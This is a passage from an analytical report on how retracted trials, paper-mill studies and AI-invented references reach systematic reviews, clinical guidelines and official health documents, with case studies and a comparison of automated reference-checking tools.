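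Two smaller studies found milder effects. Graña Possamai and colleagues recalculated 166 meta-analyses from reviews in leading general medical journals. According to their research centre, CRESS, 11% changed in significance and 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original confidence interval. But an estimate can stay within that interval while the conclusion changes, as in the honest version of the drug A example. In 14% of the reviews, the interpretation of the abstract's findings would have needed a clinically meaningful change. Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021), in *What difference might retractions make?*, based their main analysis on 50 meta-analyses and judged the overall harm to scientific knowledge to be "contained". All three studies suggest that removing a retracted trial changes the conclusions of a substantial minority of meta-analyses, but not most.

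### From distorted reviews to guidelines

Xu and colleagues looked for guidelines that had used the most seriously affected reviews. They counted a meta-analysis as substantially affected if removing the retracted trials changed both the direction and significance of its result, or reversed an effect that remained significant. They found 218 such meta-analyses in 68 reviews, and 157 English-language guideline documents that had used evidence from those reviews. Of these documents, 89 were clinical practice guidelines, 42 were consensus statements, and the rest were position statements and similar papers.

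Most of the 218 meta-analyses probably lost all their evidence rather than reversing their result. Journals had retracted every trial in 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses. Xu and colleagues treated these as a special case of changed direction and significance because no evidence remained, and these 205 could make up about nine in ten of the 218. For a guideline panel, this may be as bad as a reversal, because the review no longer has a trial to support what it reported about that outcome.

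One example is a review of drugs against nausea after surgery. Across 19 trials, patients given droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than those given granisetron. The three trials that have not been retracted showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia did not use the comparison with granisetron, but it relied on the review when it called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established". However, all eight trials in the review's comparison of droperidol and placebo for dizziness have been retracted.

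Each of the 157 documents drew on a distorted review, but nobody has counted how many of their recommendations were wrong. Another reply in The BMJ makes the same point, noting that panels also consider how certain the evidence is, the balance of outcomes and what patients value. The number of exposed documents may be higher than 157, because the search covered only guidelines in English and left out network meta-analyses and guidelines that had cited a retracted trial directly.

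Xu and colleagues also state that each retracted trial contaminates about three reviews, and that each of those reviews contaminates almost three guidelines. The first average leaves out the 1,018 trials they did not find in any meta-analysis, and the second covers only the 68 most affected reviews. The same reply multiplies the two to get nine guidelines per retracted trial, which greatly overstates the typical reach of such a trial.

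### Twelve trials from one research group

Avenell, Stewart and colleagues (2019) followed one set of trials in more detail in *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers*. A research group in Japan had reported that vitamins or bone drugs greatly reduced hip fractures in older people with stroke, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. By May 2019, journals had retracted 27 of the group's 33 suspect trial reports, for reasons that included fabrication and plagiarism. Avenell and colleagues chose the 12 with hip fracture data that had appeared in influential journals.

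By August 2016 the 12 reports had been cited 1,158 times in total, counting an article once for each report it cited. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes these citations as 1,158 publications. The citing publications included 68 reviews, guidelines and clinical trials. Avenell and colleagues judged that the findings of 13 of these would probably change if the suspect reports were removed, and they were unsure about another eight.

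The figure of 13 out of 68 understates the damage, because 32 of the 68 publications were new clinical trials and four were reviews that cited the suspect trials without using their data. Of the remaining 32 reviews and guidelines, 13 (41%) would probably have changed without those trials, including five of the nine guidelines or reviews written to inform policy. The trials had this much influence because there was little other research on fractures in these patients.

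Vitamin K is the clearest case. A 2006 meta-analysis found that it cut the odds of a hip fracture by 77% (odds ratio 0.23, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.47). Without three of the suspect trials, the odds ratio was 0.30 with an interval of 0.05 to 1.74, so vitamin K might have prevented most hip fractures or caused more of them. As in the second version of the drug A example, removing the trials changed the estimate little but made it much less certain.

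The meta-analysis already included the second calculation when it was published in 2006, a decade before the first retractions, because the three trials came from one centre and involved patients at unusually high risk. The journal version of Japan's 2011 osteoporosis guideline cites only the meta-analysis as evidence that vitamin K prevents fractures, and it omits the caveat about the three trials.

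The trials influenced later research too. Eight new trials cited them as part of their rationale. One of these gave B vitamins or a placebo to 2,919 older people for two years and found no effect on fractures. Avenell and colleagues found no trials by other groups that tested bisphosphonates, a common type of bone drug, in people with stroke, Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. They suspect that the false results had convinced researchers and funders that the question was settled.

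### Years without a correction

In November 2018 Avenell and colleagues checked whether anyone had reconsidered the 68 publications. Journals had retracted half of the 12 trials more than two years earlier. Only the vitamin K meta-analysis had a published reassessment, and its authors corrected the article.

Authors who did not correct their reviews may not have known about the retractions. Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*. They identified 88 reviews and guidelines that cited one research group's 27 retracted trials as evidence, and judged that the findings of 45 would probably change if those trials were removed. In September and October 2020 they sent up to three emails about 86 of the publications. Writing to three authors instead of one raised the share that replied from 40% to 62%, but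 neither this nor copying in the journal's editor led to more corrections. Only nine publications had been corrected a year later, so lack of awareness can explain only part of the delay.

The problem extends beyond this group's trials. One of the replies in The BMJ cites a study by Kataoka and colleagues of 127 reviews and guidelines that had used already retracted trials without any warning. None had been corrected. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* puts the share of systematic reviews corrected after a retraction at 5%.

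Many reviewers also miss retractions that have already happened. In VITALITY, 324 of the 847 reviews (38%) were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Panels and reviewers can exclude unreliable trials when they know about a problem. The Brazilian Society of Cardiology, for example, left three suspect heart trials out of its guideline on patients having surgery and explained why, even though the journals had not yet retracted them.

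In June 2026, Cochrane, whose reviews many guideline panels use, began systematically searching its published reviews for retracted studies. Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them* reports that just under 1% of more than 9,500 reviews included retracted studies in their analyses. Cochrane plans to add a note to each affected review while its authors work out whether the conclusions still hold.

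Even Cochrane is slow to reassess reviews that include retracted studies. In December 2023, software flagged four retracted papers in its review of antioxidants for reduced fertility. Cochrane added a note to the review a year later, and an assessment of its results followed in March 2026. By then, journals had retracted seven of the included studies and attached warnings to two more. The authors will remove all nine from the analysis in the next update.

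Bero (2025), a senior research integrity editor at Cochrane, lists some of the obstacles to correcting reviews that include retracted trials in *Systematic reviews and retractions*. Review authors need time and a willingness to redo the analysis, and Cochrane won't publish an update without a new literature search. There is also no agreement on how much retracted data a review can contain before Cochrane should retract the review itself. When the new rules were being developed, some people wanted a limit of 15% of the data and others wanted more than 50%.

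### Why these percentages don't apply to invented studies

Reviewers can extract numbers from a retracted trial but usually not from an invented study, so an invented study usually has no weight in the pooled estimate. VITALITY's figures of 8.4% and 16.0% therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from fabricated references. They also don't apply to retracted trials in general, because they cover only the minority that reviewers had already pooled.

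Retracted articles and fabricated references can look like similar problems when researchers count affected reviews. In *Citation Contamination of Systematic Review Literature in the Life Sciences*, Tang and Cai (2024) found citations of retracted paper-mill articles in 179 of 100,000 systematic reviews, or about one in 560. The Lancet audit found fabricated references in a similar share of reviews of all kinds, one in 600. But the review with the most paper-mill citations cited all 13 in its results section, where reviewers report their evidence. A fabricated reference is more likely to support a sentence in the introduction or discussion.

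Retracted studies are also cited in background sentences. Fanelli and colleagues examined 156 meta-analyses that cited a study at least a year after its retraction. Of these, 74 (47%) cited the study only as background, and most if not all of these citations appeared to be favourable and did not mention the retraction. These background citations are the closest parallel to an invented reference. Nobody has measured their effect, because researchers can recalculate a pooled estimate but have no equivalent way to find out whether a background sentence changed a panel's mind.

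The evidence on repair applies better to invented references, although they differ from retracted trials in ways that could make correction easier or harder. Invented references are much easier to expose, because a librarian can often establish within an hour that a cited paper doesn't exist. Other research groups had raised concerns about the Japanese trials as early as 2004 to 2007, but the first retractions came in 2016. Deleting an invented reference and the sentence it supports also takes less work than redoing a meta-analysis.

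Cochrane finds retracted trials by matching its reviews against the Retraction Watch database. An invented study can't appear there because no journal published it, so none can retract it. A guideline panel would have to learn that the study doesn't exist from a correction to the review that cited it, or by searching for the study itself.

A panel or review team that does discover the problem may not treat it as urgent. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies* applies only to studies that a review includes as evidence. If a retracted study appears only in the introduction or discussion, the review's authors should remove the citation and the accompanying text at the next update, however long that takes. Ella Flemyng told Retraction Watch that Cochrane did not want to prioritise such citations. This is a reasonable use of limited time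 for retracted trials, because the main danger is their data. But an invented reference would usually appear in the introduction or discussion, so its removal would also wait for the next update.

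## Retracted and paper-mill studies in guideline reference lists

Some guidelines cite retracted papers directly rather than through a review. A panel can usually discover a retraction by looking up the paper, so these citations are a rough test of what panels check before they publish. How panels use the papers also matters, because an invented study would most likely enter a guideline as support for a claim.

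### Retractions matched against 20,553 guidelines

*Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, a 2025 conference abstract by Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, compared the reference lists of 20,553 guidelines with a list of 63,047 retracted publications. The guidelines dated from 1991 to 2025 and came from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research. The collection should contain only the latest version of each guideline. The list of retractions came from Dimensions, a publication database, which had combined records from Crossref, PubMed and Retraction Watch.

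| What the guideline cited | Guidelines | References | Retracted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any paper that a journal has retracted, before or after the guideline came out (probable meaning) | 487 | 596 | 319 |
| A paper retracted up to five years earlier | 179 | 204 | 134 |
| A paper retracted more than five years earlier | 107 | 126 | 73 |

It is unclear what the first row includes. The abstract describes those papers as "retracted after citation", which, taken literally, would exclude everything in the other two rows. But Besançon and colleagues give the 179 and 107 guidelines as percentages of the 487, which makes sense only if the 487 include them.

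The abstract also gives a count of 398 pairs of a guideline and an already retracted paper, but the last two rows of the table add up to only 330 references. The other 68 may be cases where the guideline and the retraction appeared in the same year, which the team counted as citations made before the retraction.

On this reading, 2.4% of the guidelines cite a paper that a journal has retracted. A guideline can appear in both of the lower rows, so the number that cited an already retracted paper is between 179 and 286, or 0.9% to 1.4% of the total. The remaining 266 references are to papers retracted in the year the guideline came out or later, and most of the panels that cited them could not have known about the retractions.

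These counts leave out guidelines that relied on a retracted trial only through a review. Many of the 157 guideline documents that Xu and colleagues linked to distorted reviews may not have cited a retracted trial themselves.

Panels can cite a recently retracted paper in good faith, because a guideline takes years to write and a panel member may have read and saved the paper before the journal withdrew it. That excuse is much weaker for the 126 references to papers retracted more than five years earlier. Some panels may have copied these references from a previous edition of the guideline, and somebody might once have read the papers. Even so, either nobody looked them up again before the new edition came out, or nobody noticed or acted on the retractions.

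### Background and support for claims

Besançon and colleagues read a random sample of 42 guideline-reference pairs to see how panels had used the retracted papers. They could not find a retraction notice for four references that their data marked as retracted. If all four were in the sample and had been marked wrongly, and the same error rate held across all 330 references, about 300 of them would be to retracted papers.

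Citing a retracted paper isn't always a mistake. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* points out that authors may be listing a study they excluded or discussing the retraction itself. But in the sample of 42, only two citations expressed any doubt about the retracted paper's methods or conclusions, and none mentioned the retraction.

With only 42 citations in the sample, up to about 8% of all guideline citations made after a retraction could still mention the retraction. Among biomedical papers in general, more than 94% of such citations don't mention it, according to *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis*. So there is no sign that guideline panels are more careful than other medical authors, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

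Most of the citations in the sample provided background or supported claims and recommendations, but Besançon and colleagues don't report how many did each. The difference matters because a retracted trial cited for a drug's benefit could be the reason for prescribing it, while a retracted survey cited for how common a disease is may have had no effect on treatment.

### Retracted trials as evidence

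Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022) separated these uses more clearly in *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*. They searched the Retraction Watch database for titles containing "random" and found 98 retracted randomised trials. They then used Web of Science, a citation index, to find 335 systematic reviews and 25 guidelines that cited these trials. Two people independently recorded where the citation appeared in each article.

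Of the 360 articles, 157 came out after the trial's retraction, and 86 of those (55%) used it in their evidence synthesis, the part that combines or weighs the studies. The other 71 cited it elsewhere. Of the 203 articles published before the retraction, 149 (73%) used the trial as evidence. The share may have fallen because some authors noticed the problem and left the trial out of their analysis.

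But many authors either missed the retraction or didn't mention it, and 77 of the 86 articles (90%) used the retracted trial without any caution. The median gap between a trial's retraction and the article's publication was 871 days, and for a quarter of the articles it was at least 1,765 days (nearly five years), so most authors had enough time to find out.

Nobody had corrected any of these 77 articles, or any of the 127 in the study's larger final version. Kataoka and colleagues also looked at articles that had used a trial as evidence before its retraction. Authors had corrected 6 of 130 systematic reviews (5%) and 2 of 18 guidelines (11%). A guideline counted as corrected only if its explanation of the recommendation was changed in response to the retraction. The guideline percentage is uncertain because it depends on just two corrected documents, and it fell to 5% (2 of 43) in the final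 version. Corrections typically took more than two and a half years.

Journals and databases are partly to blame. Kataoka and colleagues note that PubMed is sometimes slow to show a retraction, and that it can be hard to find even on the journal's own website. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) argues that how publishers disclose and label retractions determines whether later researchers and policymakers can respond. There is also no one responsible for telling the people who have already cited the paper. The standard advice to editors is to make a retraction visible wherever the paper appears online, but Kataoka and colleagues point out that this doesn't include informing other journals whose articles cite the paper.

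Kataoka and colleagues call it "tantamount to scientific misconduct" to keep citing and using retracted trials. That goes too far for authors who didn't know about the retraction, especially since Kataoka and colleagues also explain how easily they could have missed it. The charge fits better when authors keep a trial after being told it was retracted.

The delay was often shorter for paper-mill studies. The published version of Tang and Cai's *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) counted 124 citations of paper-mill articles made after their retraction, only 13 of them more than 500 days later. Many of these reviewers may have finished their searches before the journals retracted the articles, so checking once at the start of a review would not have been enough.

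### The Pharmakon papers

All these counts depend on a journal having retracted the paper. Journals leave many paper-mill studies unretracted, so comparing a guideline's references with retraction records will not identify them.

McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026), in *Beyond Retractions*, describe the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network as a fabricated research collective that was active mainly from 2019 to 2022. Their inquiry began in March 2022, when an academic complained on Twitter that a published paper had plagiarised their work. The paper acknowledged funding from the network, but the investigators found no such funder in the registry of research organisations they consulted. They later found 120 publications that named the network, in 56 journals from 12 publishers.

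The network used social media to invite submissions to special issues, including at least one call for review articles. Its publications therefore include reviews, which a guideline author might turn to for a quick summary. Half of the 120 had at least 41 citations. By late 2025 journals had retracted only three papers connected with the network, so a panel that checked every reference for retractions would have accepted nearly all of the network's papers.

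In *Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research*, McIntosh (2026) searched for citations to a much larger set of nearly 2,000 publications. Clinical guidelines had cited 12 of them, policy documents 57 and patents 480. These are counts of cited papers, so the number of guidelines could be lower than 12 if one guideline cited several of the papers, or higher if several guidelines cited the same one.

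Guidelines cited twelve of the network's nearly 2,000 papers, or about 0.6%, which hardly justifies the statement in Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) that guidelines frequently cite the network's studies. "Frequently" fits patents much better, since they cited about a quarter of the papers.

It's also doubtful that all of the nearly 2,000 papers came from the network. Retraction Watch reports that each has at least one co-author who lists the network as an affiliation. But McIntosh, Draux and colleagues searched the full text of publications for the network's name and found only 140 articles as of January 2025 (*How a Questionable Research Network Manipulated Scholarly Publishing*). The network was no longer active by then, so it can't have produced another 1,800 papers since.

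The larger set probably includes other work by the same people. McIntosh traced 278 of the authors and found that more than 90% kept publishing after the network was exposed in 2022. At about seven papers each, they could easily account for nearly 2,000. If so, the 12 papers cited in guidelines are best understood as having a questionable connection, since some may be honest research by people who once bought a place on an author list or joined a Pharmakon paper without knowing what the network was.

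McIntosh also states that questionable research has the same chance as other literature of influencing policy and clinical guidance. Testing this would require comparing the 0.6% with the rate for ordinary papers of the same age, subject and type. Besançon and colleagues listed 63,047 retracted papers and found 319 of them, about 0.5%, in guidelines. That rate is close to the 0.6%, but their list covers all of science, including many subjects that no medical guideline would cite, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

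### Whether a background citation can change a recommendation

Most of this arguably does little harm. A panel that cites a retracted paper only for background could delete the reference without changing any recommendation. Neither Besançon and colleagues nor Kataoka and colleagues tested whether any recommendation would change. Many background statements, such as that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, are also true whatever their source, so citing a retracted paper for them doesn't make a guideline's advice wrong.

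The objection is weaker when the background sentence contains a number that the panel needs for its decision. In the drug A example, the rate of early kidney injury is 4.4% in the real studies and 10% in the invented one. If a test at two weeks caught every case, testing 1,000 patients would find 44 cases at the real rate and 100 at the invented one. A panel that considered the test worth its cost only if it found at least 50 cases would recommend it because of the invented study. Yet the guideline might cite the figure only in a paragraph on how common kidney injury is, and someone sorting the references by use would probably label the invented study as background.

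If ten sound studies support the same sentence, the panel can remove a false one and keep the sentence, but if the false study is the only source, the panel should also remove the sentence and any advice that relied on it. A false study is most likely to be the only source on subjects with little research, where an LLM writing from memory also seems most likely to invent one.

Some background citations could change a recommendation, but probably only a minority. To find out how many, researchers would have to sample guidelines, remove each unreliable reference together with the claim it supports, and check whether the recommendation still follows. Avenell and colleagues made similar judgements about the Japanese hip fracture trials, but those trials had supplied treatment data. Background references would be harder to assess because panels seldom record which statements influenced their decisions.

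### What a single lookup would catch

Looking up a reference can expose an invented study at any stage of a guideline project, but it can miss a retracted or paper-mill study. Suppose a panel member looks up the 900-patient study of drug A. If the study is invented, there is no article to find. If it is a real trial that a journal later retracts, a lookup before the retraction finds nothing wrong, so the panel has to check again just before publishing the guideline. If it is a paper-mill study that no journal has retracted, the panel member finds a normal-looking article, and only someone who examines the data or the authors closely will become suspicious.

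Retracted papers in guidelines are weak evidence that panels would let invented studies through. A panel that cites a retracted trial may have read it thoroughly and failed only to check it a second time, but a panel can't have read a study that doesn't exist. The figure of 0.9% to 1.4% therefore can't be used to estimate how many guidelines contain invented references.

Invented studies should also be less likely than comparable retracted papers to reach a guideline. A panel can find a retracted trial through PubMed, a journal's website or any paper that cites it, but it can normally come across an invented study only in a paper that cites it, a stray Google Scholar entry or a chatbot's answer. Most invented studies are probably cited by only one paper, and most papers never influence a guideline.

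The retracted papers show that panels often skip a simple check when they already trust a reference. Looking up a paper retracted more than five years ago should usually take a few minutes, yet 107 guidelines cite at least one such paper. A panel member who copies a sentence and its reference from a review has the same reason to skip the lookup, since the review's authors presumably read the study. If they took the reference from a chatbot without checking it, the panel's lookup would be the first anyone had done.

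## Invented references in official health documents

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly named a clinical guideline that cites a nonexistent study or relies on a review that does, at least in English. Topaz says his team is finding invented references in guidelines, but the team doesn't seem to have published data on this. The confirmed cases involve other official health documents: a US government report on children's health, slides for a committee that advises on US vaccine policy, and a Canadian province's plan for its health workforce.

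### Topaz's statements about guidelines

Topaz's statements about guidelines differ in strength. In a warning to CBS News, he predicted that fake references will end up in guidelines. In the press release from Columbia Nursing, he said that some already "appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care". He went further in an interview with MedPage Today, reposted in Awesome Capital's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), saying that additional analysis was finding fabricated citations in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. He described a clinician who looks up the articles cited in a guideline and finds that they "lead to nowhere".

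The statement about systematic reviews has some support, because the affected papers in the Lancet audit reportedly include 79 systematic reviews. But Topaz may mean more specifically that other authors copied invented studies from the paper that cited 18 of them. That would be much stronger evidence that fabricated references spread from one paper to another. Nobody can check which meaning is right without the names of the reviews.

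The statement about guidelines is harder to assess because it comes without a guideline's name, a count or a description of the search. The team's September paper doesn't provide these details, since it tests what Topaz and colleagues could get 26 LLMs to produce. The further analysis may well be correct, but outsiders need to see the references to check it. A false alarm is serious for a medical society accused of citing a study that doesn't exist, even though it would hardly affect a count of thousands.

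The audit team may already have the data to name some guidelines with invented references. Medical societies often publish their guidelines in journals, so the 2.5 million papers in the audit presumably include some. If guidelines were affected as often as other papers in the audit, about one in 880 would contain an invented reference. At the higher rate that Nature's journalists found for 2025 publications, about one in 62 would. Guidelines have long reference lists, which would raise the rate, but they also have many authors who might notice a mistake.

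It is even more likely that some guideline has cited an affected review. In Lunny and colleagues' sample, the 44 guidelines that used reviews cited between five and six each. At the audit's average rate of one affected review in 600, a guideline citing six reviews published since 2023 would have about a 1% chance of including an affected one, or about ten in a thousand such guidelines. This estimate assumes that panels are no better than chance at avoiding affected reviews, and it does not account for whether they used the sentence with the invented reference.

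Citing an affected review is also less serious than some accounts suggest, because an invented reference in a review's introduction does not change its pooled estimate. The Decoder, for example, reports the audit team's concern that the entire chain of evidence behind treatment decisions is compromised if a guideline cites a paper with partly fabricated sources.

The lack of a named guideline is therefore only weak evidence that no guideline contains invented references. It may also be too early to find many that do. Such references became common only after mid-2024, and guidelines take years to write, so many panels that published in 2025 would have collected most of their sources before then.

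### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US government commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on the causes of chronic disease in children. Officials promoted it as "gold standard" science, according to Science's *Officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children’s health*. A week later, *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, from the nonprofit news outlet NOTUS, revealed that seven of the report's sources did not appear to exist.

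The report cited more than 500 studies and other sources, so the seven were at most 1.4% of the total. That is still about five times the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for biomedical papers in August 2025.

The reporters used simple checks. One reference was to a study of mental health and substance use among teenagers during the pandemic, supposedly in JAMA Pediatrics. Its DOI link didn't work, and the journal issue contained no such article. The reporters contacted the epidemiologist listed as first author, Katherine Keyes, who said she had studied the subject but had not written that paper.

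Two other missing studies were cited to illustrate how drug advertising had led to more prescriptions of antidepressants and ADHD medication for children. Neither was in the table of contents of the journal cited. The university of one supposed author, Robert Findling, confirmed that he had not written the article.

The asthma reference comes closest to a clinical question. According to the report, 25% to 40% of mild cases were overprescribed, and it cited a paper on oral corticosteroids for children. A Google search for the exact title found only the government report. The supposed first author, the lung specialist Harold Farber, said he hadn't written the paper and had never worked with the other people listed. He had done similar research, but it covered one Medicaid programme in Texas from 2011 to 2015. He called it "a tremendous leap of faith" to apply those results to the whole country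 in 2025, so citing his real study would not have supported the claim either.

NOTUS also found that the report misrepresented real studies. The report cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone works as well as medication or better, but the review hadn't examined therapy. It cited another study as research on screen time and sleep in children, although the participants were college students. Checking only that each cited paper exists would not catch these errors.

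The White House attributed the problems to formatting. A health department spokesperson said the government had corrected minor errors and that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". The government removed the seven references, and NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version.

"Formatting" poorly describes a reference to a nonexistent study. Other evidence may have supported the same claims, but the government would need to identify that evidence for each claim to show that the substance was unaffected.

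The seven references look like the work of an LLM because they combine real researchers, suitable journals and believable titles. That is strong circumstantial evidence, but the government did not explain in its replies to NOTUS how the references got into the report. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told PolitiFact that without clear disclosure or verification, readers can't know whether such information has real evidence behind it.

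The seven are hard to connect to particular recommendations because the report described supposed causes of illness, and the commission planned to publish its strategy separately in August 2025. But the commission presented the report as an evidence-based foundation for government policy, so a false figure on asthma prescriptions could have shaped which problems the strategy addressed.

### A slide for the US vaccine committee

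The second case came closer to a decision about medical care. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines Americans should receive, and has guided the policy of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) since 1964. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members and appointed new ones. Their first meeting was to include a presentation on thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative still used in some flu vaccines.

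The speaker was Lyn Redwood, a former leader of Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that Kennedy founded. The CDC posted her slides before the meeting, and one cited a study as evidence that thimerosal has long-term effects on the brain. David Boulware, a doctor at the University of Minnesota, was curious about such a strong statement and searched for the study. He couldn't find it and raised the problem on social media, according to the Star Tribune's *As CDC vaccine experts debate study data, U fact-checker finds errors*.

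The reference seemed to point to work by Robert Berman, a professor emeritus at the University of California, Davis. Berman said in a CNN story carried by KRDO that, as far as he knew, the study did not exist. He had published a paper with a similar title in 2008, but in a different journal and using different animals. That paper found no evidence that thimerosal at vaccine levels affected the mouse behaviours his team considered relevant to autism.

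Somebody may have garbled the reference to Berman's real paper, which would make it partly a reference error. But correcting the title and journal would not have fixed the slide, because the real paper contradicted it. An LLM can mix real and false details in this way, and so can a person working from memory or someone else's notes. Nobody appears to have established which happened here.

Reuters was the first news organisation to report the problem. According to its story in The Express Tribune, the CDC then posted a new version of the presentation without the slide. This was on a Tuesday, two days before Redwood spoke.

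In all three votes on thimerosal, the committee opposed flu vaccines that contain it. The invented study had been removed from the presentation by then, so the votes can't have formally relied on it, although members might have seen the earlier slides. The remaining evidence was still unsound. *Presentation Before CDC Vaccine Panel Misleads About Thimerosal* (2025) explains that Redwood made unfounded or misleading claims about the preservative, and that studies of several health problems, including neurological conditions, support its safety.

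The committee's preparation for the votes was a larger problem than one reference. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Influenza vaccines and thimerosal* criticises the committee for relying on a single presentation by a self-described "private citizen". A systematic search would probably have found Berman's 2008 paper and its actual results.

### Newfoundland and Labrador's health workforce plan

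On 29 May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a plan to address its shortage of doctors, nurses and other health staff. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote it for nearly C$1.6 million. The plan projects the need for workers in 21 occupations over ten years and makes more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025).

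Almost six months later, a local news site reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false or appeared false. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* describes three of them in detail.

Two references concerned the cost of keeping or hiring staff. The plan stated that financial incentives save money because they cost less than recruiting and training replacements, and cited a cost-effectiveness study of rural nurses. Martha MacLeod, who was listed as an author, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. The plan also stated that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy, and cited a study that listed Gail Tomblin Murphy as an author. She said the study didn't exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named.

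The plan cited the third reference to support a statement that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress. Its link for the reference led to an article on another subject. The society that owns the journal later confirmed that it had never published the cited study.

AI use is better established in the Newfoundland and Labrador case than in the American ones. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte says it did not use AI to write the plan but "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. The firm promised to correct those citations and said the changes would not affect the findings.

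The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations* reports that when the story first appeared, the province said it had asked Deloitte to review the plan and that the firm stood by its conclusions. The province had therefore left the first check to the company whose work was in question, and Deloitte had defended its findings before finishing that check.

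The health department later gave a more specific defence, quoted in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026). The department said that the plan's long-term value lies in its model for forecasting staff needs, and that the false citations did not affect this model. This is plausible, because a projection of how many nurses the province will need doesn't obviously depend on a study of what it costs to recruit them.

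The defence is weaker for the advice on recruitment and retention. Before paying bonuses, a government needs to know whether they cost less than replacing staff. The plan's advice may have had other support, but at least two statements about costs each cited a nonexistent study. No published account traces a particular recommendation to either statement, so it is unclear whether any of the plan's advice would have changed without them.

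Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained to its accounting regulator. In The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*, he calls using AI for citations a "very backwards way to do research" because researchers should review the literature before drawing conclusions. The regulator opened an investigation but dropped it in May 2026. The contract was with Deloitte's consulting company, and the regulator oversees only the accounting firm.

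Bruce's criticism also applies to Deloitte's defence. If the firm could replace the citations without reconsidering any finding, the cited research probably hadn't led to those findings. Topaz described the same habit to CBS News, in which an author states something as a fact and then asks AI for a citation. The statement may be true, as the one about respiratory therapists probably is, but the reference gives the reader no reason to believe it.

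### How official documents differ from guidelines

The American report and the Canadian plan used references to support individual statements in a long text, so somebody could add a reference without opening the study. None of the documents discussed here was a clinical guideline based on systematic reviews, in which reviewers have to obtain each study to extract its data.

The official documents therefore give reason to worry about the explanatory text of guidelines, and about guidelines written without a systematic search, but they are weak evidence of how often invented studies get into evidence tables. Unlike a consulting firm, a medical society's panel consists largely of specialists, who are more likely to know the main studies in their field and wonder why they have never heard of one.

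The government bodies involved have not explained in detail how they checked these references before publication. Any checks they made missed problems that outsiders found through basic searches and emails to the supposed authors. Checking a journal's table of contents was enough to show that several of the American studies were missing, and a single doctor found the problem with the vaccine slide. Finding these errors required no specialist knowledge or AI detection software, which suggests a failure to look up the references.

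How soon people notice invented references seems to depend partly on how much attention a document gets. Reporters exposed the American report within a week, and the vaccine slide didn't last until the meeting. Both concerned bitterly disputed policies, so many people had a reason to check them. The Canadian plan stayed online for almost six months, and The Independent reported on it only after invented sources were found in the same province's education plan.

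Journalists pay far less attention to most clinical guidelines than to Kennedy's health policies. But specialists read the guidelines, and some may find their own names on studies they never wrote. Keyes, Farber and MacLeod could each reject a false reference immediately, but only after a reporter showed it to them.

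## Reference checks at journals and guideline bodies

People exposed the invented studies in official health documents by looking them up. Journals can automate much of that work, and many now do. The software also mistakenly flags real references, sometimes a great many, so a person still has to check the results.

### How an automated check works

A checking program splits a reference list into entries, and each entry into its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. It then searches for each work in one or more databases. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free tool of the same name that searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Using three databases lowers the risk that a gap in one of them makes a real paper look invented.

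Next the program compares the reference with what it found. For the invented 900-patient study of drug A, it might find a real paper with a similar title but different authors, and the DOI in the reference might belong to something else. The program can't determine for certain whether the author garbled a real reference or a chatbot made one up, so CheckIfExist also has labels for partial matches and mismatches.

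A person should then check the doubtful cases. When Naddaf and Quill's team at Nature checked suspicious publications by hand, they followed the references' links or DOIs, searched the web for the titles, and finally looked through the archives of the cited journals.

A general chatbot is a poor substitute for a dedicated reference check. The Decoder mentions CiteAudit, an open-source checking system whose developers found that commercial LLMs were bad at catching their own reference problems.

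### Five tools and 104 references

In July 2026 Badalova and Mayr, of the GESIS institute for the social sciences in Cologne, tested five available tools on three documents with 104 references. They had checked every reference by hand and judged 33 problematic. Their counts are enough to calculate each tool's precision (the share of flagged references that were problematic) and recall (the share of problematic references that the tool flagged). RefChecker, for example, flagged 68 references, 32 of them problematic, so its precision was 32/68 and its recall 32/33.

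| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 94% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 88% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 73% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 55% |

Three of the tools found nearly all the problematic references, but about half of their flags were wrong. HalRef did no better than flagging references at random, which would have had a precision of about 32% because 32% of the references were problematic.

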